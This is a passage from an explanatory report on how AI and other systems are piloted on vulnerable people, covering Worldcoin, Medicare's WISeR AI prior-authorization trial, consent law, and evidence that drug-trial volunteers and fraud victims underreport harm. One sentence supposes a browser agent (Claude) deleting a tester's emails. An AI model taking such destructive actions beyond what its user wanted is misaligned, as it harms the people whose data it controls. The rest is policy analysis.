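Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project founded by Altman, is the clearest example of a company starting with people in a weak position. Its device, the Orb, scans people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Worldcoin's representatives visited villages in West Java, along with markets, campuses and metro stops in two dozen countries, mostly developing ones. This account comes from a 2022 MIT Technology Review investigation by Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test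 Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*.

The representatives offered cash, AirPods or the promise of future wealth for biometric data, but said little about what the company intended to do. In some places they also paid local officials. According to Fortune (2023), the investigation found evidence of deceptive and exploitative recruitment in countries such as Indonesia, Ghana and Chile.

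People could refuse an Orb scan, so they were not captive in the way a benefits claimant is. But a small payment is harder to turn down on a low income, and a person who doesn't know what a company plans to do with a scan can't judge whether the payment is worth it. The loss is also hard to reverse, because people can't replace an iris as they can a password. BuzzFeed News found that Worldcoin had stored almost half a million iris scans and had not committed to a date for deleting them. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Web3 and communities at risk* (2022) reports 450,000 high-resolution images of bodies, faces and eyes, taken from people across the Global South.

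Nearly everyone who had joined the project by the end of July 2023 had joined as a tester. Fortune reports that more than 2.1 million people had registered by then, and The Conversation reports that about 2 million had signed up during the testing phase.

Some of these early users objected. BuzzFeed News said in the headline of its investigation, quoted in full by Tech Policy Press, that Worldcoin had "angered the very people it claims to be helping". Worldcoin and the Facebook test are well known because people objected and journalists wrote about it. A similar test that drew no attention would be much harder to find, so these two cases can show that companies have started with people in weak positions, but not how often.

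### When the testers are not the people at risk

Anthropic and Recidiviz both say they recruit "trusted testers". Anthropic's testers let Claude act in their own browsers, so if it deletes emails, the emails are usually theirs. Recidiviz's testers are the officers and prison case managers who use its transcription tool. They give the feedback, but errors mainly affect the people described in the notes.

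Inagaki sets a demanding standard for protecting those people. Recidiviz counts it as a failure if the tool misrepresents what someone said and that person ends up under the wrong level of supervision, however well it works for everyone else.

There is also a good argument for running the pilot. Many officers already use general-purpose AI tools for this work, and Inagaki warns that errors in the tools' output often go undetected. A person under supervision may be better off with a new tool whose output reviewers check than with an officer's own chatbot, whose output nobody checks. The pilot may therefore reduce the overall risk to these people, although it doesn't give them any choice about taking part.

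Nava, a company that builds technology for government agencies, proposed keeping the people at risk out of the early tests. It was developing a tool to help identify families who qualify for public benefits such as food assistance and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector* (Esposito, Gaudet and Leadholm, 2024) describes a plan to test the tool with benefits navigators, the professionals who help people apply. The team would compare the tool's answers with those of experienced navigators, and the tests would "never affect vulnerable populations".

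The plan relies on experts' ability to recognise a wrong answer before it harms anyone. It also treats telling an eligible family that it doesn't qualify as worse than the opposite mistake, because the family could lose its benefits. The team therefore intended to have caseworkers check anyone the tool judged ineligible.

However, the people who use a tool after experts have tested it may be worse at catching its mistakes. Esposito and colleagues cite turnover as high as 35% among child welfare workers, who often act as navigators. They hope the tool will make it easier to train others, such as library staff, to help with benefits. A new library assistant might pass on an error that a navigator with ten years' experience would have caught. Testing with experts first postpones the risk to families and probably reduces it, but some family's application will still be the first that the tool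 affects.

Esposito and colleagues also describe a more gradual approach. The UK's Government Digital Service took its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, through three internal phases before trying it with 12 people and then with 1,000. User testing produced a satisfaction rate of 65%. Starting with 12 people keeps the possible harm very small. But a satisfaction rate is a weak measure of safety for a service that answers questions about visas and legal processes, because people may be satisfied with a confident wrong answer until they act on it.

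### How far the premise holds

Operators usually start with people who are easy to reach, such as staff and existing customers, which does not in itself suggest bad intent. This first group is in a weak position mainly when other people agree to the test and the group bears the consequences of its errors.

Operators of consumer agents mostly start with people who are free to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI began with customers who could afford a high price and could decline, and Anthropic told its customers how large the risk was. Muse's first group was much larger and paid nothing, but its members also chose to set it up. These keen volunteers may still be a misleading guide to how later users will fare, but probably not mainly because they depend on the service.

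The premise is much stronger for systems that help institutions make decisions about people. An agency can recruit willing, well-informed testers from its own staff and truthfully report that they all volunteered, while the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision to run the test. Those at risk include people on probation or parole in Recidiviz's pilots, claimants when an agency tries out a welfare fraud algorithm, and patients in the trial of AI review in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people.

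## Consent, opt-out and the Medicare trial of AI review

The patients in the Medicare trial did not volunteer for it, and US law did not require the government to ask them. Since January 2026, people with traditional Medicare in six states have needed advance approval for certain treatments, and the private companies that review the requests use AI. Much of what the public knows about the trial comes from records that a lawsuit forced the government to release. Those records make it possible to compare what happened to patients with what the operator knew.

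### The parts of consent

A person consents to a pilot if they have been told about it, understand what it could do to them, and are free both to refuse and to leave later. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research ethics, lists similar conditions: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Being free to leave is different from being free to refuse, because a person can join a pilot freely and then come to depend on it. Someone who agreed to try a new payment system may be unable to return to the old one once the agency shuts it down.

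Any of these parts of consent can be missing while the others are present. In a silent canary release, nobody tells the users. Worldcoin's recruits knew that a device was scanning their eyes but knew too little about the company's plans to understand the risk. An employee may understand an AI agent well and still be unable to refuse it if a manager expects everyone to use it.

Telling people about a pilot they cannot leave still has some value, because a patient who knows that software helped to refuse a treatment can ask for a person to look at the case again.

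How freely patients can refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. Under US research regulations, researchers must tell participants that they can refuse or withdraw without losing any benefits they are otherwise entitled to. A pilot that made patients accept a new kind of review or lose their coverage would fail that standard, even if it explained the choice clearly.

### The US exemption for benefit programmes

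Those regulations, known as the Common Rule, generally require informed consent and review by an independent board when the federal government conducts or funds research on people. They usually do not cover a company that tests its own product with its own money.

The Common Rule also exempts projects that a federal agency runs, funds or approves to study public benefit programmes. The exemption covers changes to the programmes, to the way people obtain benefits, and to methods or levels of payment. Its current text expressly includes projects under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which established the Innovation Center that runs the Medicare trial. The agency must put an exempt project on a public list before starting it, but it doesn't need the participants' consent or a board's approval.

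The exemption followed a dispute over Medicaid. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), Medicaid recipients in Georgia challenged an experiment that charged them copayments for medical services. A federal district court held that the experiment was research on human subjects under the health department's own rules, so a review board had to consider whether it put the recipients at risk. The department disagreed, and in 1983 it exempted most such projects, arguing that board review was a needless burden.

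There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Governments often change benefits without asking each recipient, and an opt-out could ruin a study. If a pilot is meant to reduce unnecessary treatment, the doctors who order the most of it have the strongest reason to keep their patients out. The results would then poorly predict the policy's effects if it applied to everyone.

However, that argument is against asking every participant for consent, and the Georgia court had required only that a board review the risk. If the board had found no real danger, it could have let the copayments go ahead without each recipient's consent. The exemption removed the requirement for board review as well as the requirement for consent.

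A separate federal statute still bars the health department from funding an experimental project that the health secretary or a court finds dangerous to participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being, unless each participant consents in writing. But someone has to establish the danger first, which is difficult at the start of a pilot.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

European law requires consent for some AI tests, including tests by public bodies. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test many high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and healthcare services, so a European version of the Medicare trial could well involve one.

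The developer must send a testing plan to a national authority, whose silence for 30 days generally counts as approval. The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Participants can withdraw at any time without penalty or giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, the developer must get their consent beforehand, after explaining the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The police can skip consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

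On paper, these articles address all four parts of consent. Their main weakness is that they cover only systems still in testing. Article 61 does not apply when an agency puts a finished product into service in one district, even if the agency calls this a pilot. The system must then meet the Act's full requirements for high-risk AI. Under these, people must be told that the system is helping to make decisions about them, but they need not be asked for permission.

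Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, but those requirements are in a different chapter.

### How the Medicare trial works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) calls its Medicare trial the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. In each state, one company reviews requests for 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

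Prior authorization means getting approval before treatment. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that private insurers routinely require it, as do Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare had mostly avoided it. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which mainly covers outpatient care, required prior authorization, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

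CMS has a real problem to solve. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an otherwise harsh critique of the trial. In its call for contractors, CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health spending, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Starting with a few states is normal practice, and the USC Schaeffer Center describes pilots as a key way for Medicare to improve its services.

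The first stage is nevertheless very large. About 6.4 million people have traditional Medicare in the six states. Far fewer will need one of the listed services in a given year, but more than 18,600 people used them in Washington State alone in 2024, according to a report by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from the state. Unlike Recidiviz, which began with one or two officers, CMS started in all six states on the same day.

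### How the companies earn their fees

CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the calculation uses requests that did not lead to a paid claim. By contrast, CMS reimburses the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews.

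Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is 20%. The company earns $200 if it refuses the request and the treatment never goes ahead, and nothing if it approves. CMS has three safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- A human clinician must review every denial.
- Companies with low scores for speed and accuracy receive less money.
- A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

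Under the rules EFF obtained, low scores reduce the fee by only 5–10%, so the worst score would cut it from $200 to $180. The clinician's review is a stronger safeguard in principle, but EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. The company that employs the reviewer also has a financial interest in the decision.

The appeal rule rightly penalizes companies for wrongful denials, but only if someone appeals. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed about one in ten denials in 2024 and won four in five of those appeals, according to a headline linked in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). If people appealed as rarely in WISeR, a company would keep its fee on about 90 of every 100 wrongful denials, even if every appeal succeeded.

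Appeals may be harder to bring in WISeR. Under Medicare's usual prior authorization rules, a doctor can resubmit a refused request but cannot appeal it. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it, so a patient who goes without the treatment has no claim to appeal.

The companies have reasons to be careful, since CMS can withhold their payments and a company with a bad record might be left out if the trial expands. But they earn a fee for every refusal that stands, whether or not it was correct.

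### What patients and doctors can refuse

Accounts of the trial differ on whether doctors must take part. Ohio State University says participation is mandatory for everyone who provides the listed services. AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare* says doctors can choose whether to submit a request in advance. ASRA's *CMS Provides More Details on WISeR Prior Authorization Model* (2025) reports Innovation Center official Abe Sutton's view that participation is technically voluntary but doctors in the six states will face an added step.

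These descriptions are compatible because a doctor can skip the request but not the review. If a treatment wasn't approved in advance, the claim goes to review before Medicare pays. A doctor who skips the request therefore treats the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay, and few clinics can afford to do that regularly.

Patients have even less choice, since there is no form they can use to decline the review. They can pay for the treatment themselves if they have the money. They can move to a Medicare Advantage plan, but those plans use prior authorization far more. Or they can travel to a state outside the trial, because the rules depend on where a patient receives care. The rules can therefore also apply to patients from other states who seek treatment in one of the six trial states, according to Terzo.

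*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February 2026 he made the trip and unexpectedly learned that he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, bringing his driving time for the two trips to ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, but he hadn't gone. He told Tahir that he might go to Kansas for future treatment.

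Curry heard about the trial only when it affected him, could not decline it, and would have to cross a state line to leave it. He fits the definition of a captive participant fairly well, although someone too ill to travel would be more captive.

When individuals can't consent, their elected representatives might do so for them. In May 2026 the GAO found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The trial had been running for more than six months when the Senate considered repealing it in July. Senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal resolution, with the parties on opposite sides, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

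### What the lawsuit revealed

On January 29, 2026, EFF asked CMS for records, including any tests of the companies' AI for accuracy or bias. CMS missed its deadlines, and EFF sued in March (EFF, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2026). EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and in October Cohen and Guariglia announced the release of more than 800 more (*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, 2026).

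The clearest finding is that companies were often slow to answer requests. They are supposed to respond within 72 hours, but internal status reports showed that many requests took longer in the first months, and one had gone unanswered for 83 days. *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) says the same records showed sweeping problems, including miscommunication and frustrated providers.

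The number of denials is less certain. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, but Terzo gives 5,944 for two companies over three months. Both figures come from the released records, so they may be counts of different things.

EFF also found that Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, denied more of them than it approved. A high denial rate doesn't prove the denials were wrong, because CMS chose services it considers prone to overuse, and clinics new to the process may have sent incomplete files. Still, it is hard to believe that more than half of the requests were for care that Medicare shouldn't cover, and CMS itself questioned the company's pattern of denials.

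The trial's first weeks in Ohio may have tested the AI very little. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it had not had time to test the whole process with doctors. CMS would not postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate does not measure how well the AI judges requests.

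Faulty paperwork can hurt patients even when the AI makes no decisions. Ohio's patients still suffered under automatic approval because their doctors had to wait for an answer. In a March survey, one provider described patients calling in tears while their procedures were on hold. Another had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that comes with a decision. A third had seen three patients cry at the bedside while waiting for approval of kyphoplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured bone in the spine.

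### The agency's warnings and its defence

CMS knew about many of these problems as they happened. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies, and the letters became public in October. Hanson describes the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company and state | What CMS wrote | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | It took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
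| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal had missed a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review, and it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: several providers had complained, some letters were blank or incomplete, and its denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |

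CMS told Innovaccer to submit a plan to correct its faults and threatened to withhold payment. According to EFF, CMS also required a plan from Virtix. Hanson says this is what oversight is meant to do, and that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed. That is fair, but CMS was fixing the process after patients were already in it. If CMS had started with a few clinics in each state, it would probably have been just as quick to find an unfinished portal or a company that sent no letters, while keeping far fewer people waiting.

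Federal officials argue that the trial protects patients from unnecessary or unsafe treatment. This is a serious argument, since a needless spinal procedure harms the patient, who may never recognise the harm. CMS also maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, but a clinician can still make a wrong decision or a late one.

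Medicare Advantage gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that insurers in the program had used prior authorization to deny care that met Medicare's criteria, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

### Treatments that did not happen

The best evidence about the trial's effects on care comes from patient records rather than complaints. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University published a short study in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records, to measure how often people with traditional Medicare received the listed services each month, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

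To account for any nationwide decline in use, the researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the trial and its first six months. Relative to the trend elsewhere, epidural steroid injections fell by 15% in the six states, and the other targeted services, taken together, fell by nearly 20%.

CMS had originally planned to include some other services but never did. Use of these did not fall significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop in use of the services it did include.

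On the day WISeR began, CMS cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which Think Global Health says should reduce spending on them by 90%. Anyone who compared only the six trial states before and after January could credit the trial with savings that came from the lower price. Comparing them with other states, as the design does, largely removes the price effect because the price fell everywhere, unless the six had been unusually heavy users of skin substitutes.

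The effect shrank quickly for injections, from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three. For the other services it went from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that early problems were being fixed, that doctors were learning what reviewers wanted, or both. Delay could also have contributed. If a patient due for an injection in March received it in May, the effect would look larger in the first quarter and smaller in the second, although the patient would have spent two months in pain.

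Patients who travel could also distort the figures slightly. If the study recorded care by where it took place, a trip like the one Curry was considering would lower the count in Oklahoma and raise it in Kansas, making the drop look larger than the true loss of care. Probably too few patients travel to explain a 15% drop.

The study does not show whether patients needed the care they went without. Hannah Neprash, its lead author, calls this "the key question we can't yet answer", according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Patients received 85 of every 100 injections that the researchers would have expected. The trial did what CMS wanted if the other 15 were wasteful, but it did serious harm if they would have relieved severe pain. The usage figures would be the same in either case, so researchers would have to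 find out what happened to those patients.

An injection can also be missing because the company refused it, the request was still waiting, or the doctor never asked for it. Suppose the company refused five of the 15 missing injections, and doctors never requested the other ten because the paperwork was too much trouble or they expected a refusal. Even a perfect appeals system could then restore only five, because there would be no denial to appeal for the other ten. Those ten would also never appear in the company's error rate.

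The companies' fees, which depend on the requests they refuse, probably don't explain that part of the fall. But Medicare saves money whenever a doctor doesn't submit a request, so the savings will look good whether the paperwork deters wasteful or useful care.

### Who raised the alarm

Patients spoke up mostly to their doctors, journalists and politicians. In The Seattle Times' *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026), patients in Washington described delays and denials. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said his office had received several reports of denied claims, according to the Arizona Daily Star. EFF's list of the released records includes survey responses from medical providers, but no survey of patients.

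Doctors and hospitals supplied most of the detailed evidence. They see many patients, so they can recognise a pattern of delays that a single patient would not see, and they employ staff who deal with insurers. CMS cited complaints from providers among its reasons for writing to Virtix. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Howie (2026) reported in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* that by May, providers and lawmakers were saying that patients' health was getting worse.

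These witnesses might exaggerate the harm, because doctors and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, and a senator opposed to the trial published the hospital survey. Patients who don't know that software was involved, however, will under-report the harm. The agency's own records do support what the witnesses say about delays.

The doctors' self-interest probably helped the patients here. When an agency wrongly refuses someone a housing benefit, no clinic loses money along with them, so other pilots that participants cannot opt out of may produce far fewer warnings than this one did.

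Through the lawsuit, people outside CMS learned what the agency mostly already knew, since the status reports and warning letters were its own. But the Senate voted in July, two months before EFF published the first records.

WISeR supports only part of the argument about unreported harm. CMS judged the trial by more than complaints and departures, since it also tracked how long decisions took and acted on what it found. But it is much less able to detect wrongful denials that nobody challenges or treatments that nobody requests, and these harms matter most in deciding whether to expand the trial.

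Before the programme can expand, the law broadly requires the health secretary to find that expansion would save money without lowering the quality of care, or improve quality without raising costs. Medicare's chief actuary must also certify the effect on spending. CMS has contracts for an evaluation, but while savings appear in Medicare's accounts within months, evidence about quality requires following up the patients who were not treated.

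CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists services where approval would be more urgent, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Congress could stop the trial before it expands. The law that funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off WISeR's funding.

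## Which people report harm

Doctors and hospitals made most of the complaints in WISeR, so the trial shows little about how readily patients report harm. The second premise of the argument about unreported harm is that people in pilots report less of the harm they suffer than other people would. Testing this is difficult because researchers have to find harms that nobody reported. They have come closest in two settings that don't involve AI: drug trials that pay healthy people to take part, and frauds in which company records identify the victims.

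### Paid volunteers in drug trials

In a phase I trial, researchers give a new drug to a small group of people, often healthy ones, to look for side effects and find a safe dose. Participants usually stay in a clinic for at least part of the trial, and in the United States they typically earn $100 to $300 a day. They are supposed to report every adverse event, whatever they think caused it. But the clinic may remove them from the trial if a symptom looks worrying, so reporting one can cost them money.

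McManus and Fisher (2018), in *To Report or Not to Report*, interviewed 131 US trial volunteers about their symptoms and whether they had reported them. Of these, 84% had household incomes under $50,000, and more than a third had taken part in over ten trials. About a quarter recalled withholding a symptom or described a case where they would. The interviewers had no connection to the clinics, so volunteers could admit this without risking their place in a trial.

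The interviews show that withholding symptoms is fairly common among these volunteers, but they don't provide a reporting probability that an operator could use in a formula. The quarter is a share of volunteers, so it doesn't imply that volunteers report three-quarters of their symptoms. It includes people who hid one headache over ten trials and people who only imagined hiding one. It may also miss people who were unwilling to admit withholding symptoms, even to outsiders.

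Volunteers deciding whether to report a symptom considered their pay, their health and the quality of the trial's data. A volunteer worried about pay may hide a symptom, while one frightened by it has good reason to tell staff who can treat it. Concern for the data usually favours reporting too, since other people may later take the drug. But a volunteer who is sure a headache came from giving up coffee might think reporting it would mislead the researchers.

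Whether volunteers reported symptoms depended more on what they thought the clinic would do than on how badly they needed the money. Most of them needed it, so need alone can't explain why some reported and others didn't. For example, a volunteer earning $200 a day would lose $1,400 if the clinic sent them home with seven days left. They would expect to lose $700 on average by reporting a symptom if they thought the chance of dismissal was 50%, but $70 if they thought it was 5%.

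Most volunteers were willing to give up some pay if they thought staying silent would endanger their health or spoil the research, so McManus and Fisher reject the common view that volunteers care only about money. This is encouraging for trial organizers, because a clinic can change its dismissal policy much more easily than it can change its volunteers' incomes.

An older European survey found a similar pattern. *Adverse events and discomfort in studies on healthy subjects* (Hermann, Heger-Mahn and colleagues, 1997) used anonymous questionnaires from 440 volunteers at seven research centres in Germany and the Netherlands. Among those who had experienced adverse events, 63.0% had told medical staff promptly, 14.3% had not, and 20.3% had first asked other volunteers for advice.

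Many of the people who delayed may have told staff eventually. But delay matters in a phase I trial, where researchers may be deciding whether to raise the dose. Asking other volunteers about a symptom is also risky if an experienced participant replies that it is normal, or that mentioning it would probably get them sent home.

Some of the underreporting was unintentional. Depending on the centre, 5% to 20% of the volunteers said they could sense changes in their bodies but found them hard to describe. A benefits claimant who thinks a decision is wrong but cannot say why may have the same difficulty.

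### Explaining a symptom away

A volunteer can also notice a symptom without regarding it as harm. *Appraising Harm in Phase I Trials* (McManus, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used 131 interviews from the same research project to examine how volunteers interpreted adverse events. Nearly all the volunteers played their symptoms down, doubted that they were real, or blamed something other than the drug. One woman had seen flashes she called "lightning" but thought she had done well compared with participants who kept vomiting. Another blamed her nausea and light-headedness on overthinking.

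These volunteers may still have reported their symptoms at the time, since the interviews took place later and were about what the symptoms meant to them. But someone who believes a symptom is imaginary has less reason to report it.

The consent form may contribute to this. It lists everything that could go wrong, including very serious harms, and some volunteers found their own symptoms reassuringly minor by comparison. One woman who had run a fever once or twice said she had gone through the trial smoothly because she had none of the extreme side effects on the list. It is fair for an operator to warn pilot participants about the worst possible failures, but the warning may also lead them to think smaller failures aren't worth reporting.

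Volunteers can also think trials are risky without feeling at risk themselves. For *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials*, Fisher, McManus and colleagues (2018) interviewed 178 people and judged that 118 of them saw the trials as medium risk or higher. Yet 97 of the 178 felt personally safe from harm. One man who had taken part in 20 trials reasoned that drug companies had too much money at stake to run dangerous ones.

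How much harm people report probably also depends on how often staff see them. In an Ebola vaccine trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the group with more scheduled visits reported more adverse events, and the researchers thought the visits were the likely reason. According to *We have to amplify what we saw at EBOVAC*, men and people who worked in health facilities reported fewer events than other participants. Health workers probably know more than most people about side effects, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they reported fewer. They may have dismissed minor symptoms or had fewer symptoms, and the trial's reports can't show which.

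### Which harms silence can hide in a trial

If volunteers hide symptoms, published rates of harm in phase I trials could be too low. In 2015, according to Penn Today, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues combined the results of 394 trials at Pfizer's three phase I sites. The trials had 11,028 participants, with people counted once for each trial they joined. Of these, 34, or about 1 in 324, had a serious adverse event, meaning one that caused death, disability or a birth defect, threatened life, or required a hospital stay. The researchers linked 11 of these events to the drugs and seven to trial procedures. No participant died or suffered a lasting disability because of a drug.

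Even if volunteers had kept quiet, the worst of these harms would almost certainly have been recorded, as deaths and hospital admissions are. Clinics also run blood tests and heart traces whether or not anyone complains. In the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 28 volunteers had left a study early, and investigators had withdrawn 18 of them, mostly because tests showed changes that the volunteers could not feel.

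But the serious events in the Pfizer trials also included chest pain, blurred vision and abdominal pain. Only the volunteer can feel these at first, so someone who kept quiet about chest pain and then recovered might not be among the 34. Even if volunteers had hidden half of all serious events, the true rate would be only about 0.6%, and Emanuel's conclusion that the trials were generally safe would still hold.

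The figures for milder harms are less reliable. Researchers recorded 24,643 adverse events and classed 84.6% of them as mild, meaning they didn't interfere with normal activities. Headache was the most common. If volunteers had hidden a quarter of their symptoms, the true total would be about 33,000. Such underreporting could matter for later patients, because a dose looks easier to tolerate if volunteers don't mention feeling dizzy or sick.

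Like random assignment in an A/B test, a placebo group provides some protection if volunteers don't know whether they received the drug. But only 143 of the 394 trials used a placebo.

Newer figures from one British clinic are broadly similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials in Leeds between 2016 and 2021, with 3,194 participants and 15 serious events, or about one per 213 participants. With so few serious events, the difference from the Pfizer rate could be due to chance. Just over 55% of the Leeds participants reported at least one adverse event, compared with 63.7% in the Pfizer trials. The reports alone can't show whether the Leeds drugs caused fewer adverse events or the volunteers were less likely to report them.

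### Defrauded consumers

Very few fraud victims complain to the authorities, even though they have no place in a pilot program to lose and complaining might help them get their money back.

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, measured how few fraud victims complain. Raval used nine legal cases in which a company's own database listed the customers it had defrauded, and matched each list to complaints about that company in Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints to government agencies, the Better Business Bureaus (private bodies that take consumer complaints) and other organisations. Because the list of victims doesn't depend on who complained, dividing complaints by victims gives the actual reporting rate.

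| Type of fraud | Victims | Approximate average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications (Ideal) | 2,010,169 | $30–40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications (Platinum) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
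| Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600–8,000 | 28.8 |
| Money transfers to impostors | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

People complained far more often when they had lost a lot of money. The five cases with the smallest losses together produced about one complaint for every 1,900 victims. The three business cases, where victims lost thousands of dollars, produced about one for every 26. People who lose more are more likely to notice, and they have more reason to spend time finding out where to complain.

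The size of the loss partly explains who complains. Victims of the money transfer fraud lost only about $500 on average but complained at nearly the highest rate. About 90% of their complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, which had sent the money and were an obvious place to complain.

If a system harmed all 5,000 people in a pilot, and they complained as rarely as the victims in the largest case, the operator should expect about two complaints. At the highest rate in the table, it should expect about 720.

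A real operator would probably receive more complaints than the lower figure suggests. Consumer Sentinel doesn't count people who complained only to the company that defrauded them. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) cites surveys in which victims were much more likely to complain to the company than to the authorities. Pilot participants may also complain directly to the operator.

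The choice of cases has the opposite effect. Raval needed enough complaints for statistical analysis, so every case in the study had at least 150. The study could not include a fraud that almost nobody complained about, however many victims it had.

### Which communities complain less

Raval also used the victim lists to compare communities. The data did not include each person's race, so Raval used the racial and ethnic make-up of their zip code and controlled for its income, education, age, household size, unemployment and other characteristics. The number of complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of a zip code's population rose from 0 to 100%, and by 43% as the Hispanic share rose over the same range.

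If an area with no Black residents filed 100 complaints, an otherwise similar area where everyone was Black would file about 39 for the same number of victims. The estimates showed fewer complaints per victim in areas with more Black residents in all nine cases, though the effect in one was small and could have been chance. They showed the same pattern for Hispanic residents in seven of the nine. Because these comparisons are between places, they can't establish which residents of a mixed area didn't complain.

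One explanation Raval tested is that people in these areas were less likely to know that they had been defrauded or where to complain. If so, the gap should shrink when losses are large, because someone who has paid thousands of dollars for a business that never appeared will almost certainly notice and has good reason to look for help. For Black areas, the gap widened from 52% in the small-loss cases to 80% in the large-loss cases. For Hispanic areas, it narrowed from 76% to 47%. Raval concludes that the evidence doesn't support this explanation. That seems right for Black areas, but the Hispanic figures are consistent with a lack of information playing some part.

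Distrust of government is another possible explanation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, 26% of Black, 31% of Hispanic and 24% of white respondents agreed that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country.

Raval also compared complaints to government with complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. The gap persisted for the private bureaus, though it should have largely disappeared if distrust of government were the cause. In the case with the most even split between the two, as the Black share of an area's population rose, complaints per victim fell by 70% for government bodies and 63% for the bureaus. Across seven cases the figures were 82% and 51%, so distrust of government may still account for some of the gap in Black areas.

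The data give little support to the idea that language barriers or fear of immigration enforcement explain the lower rate of complaints per victim in Hispanic areas. Both should matter most where many residents are foreign-born. But as the Hispanic share rose, complaints per victim fell by 57% in areas where 10% of residents were born abroad and rose by 52% in areas where half were, though these estimates are imprecise.

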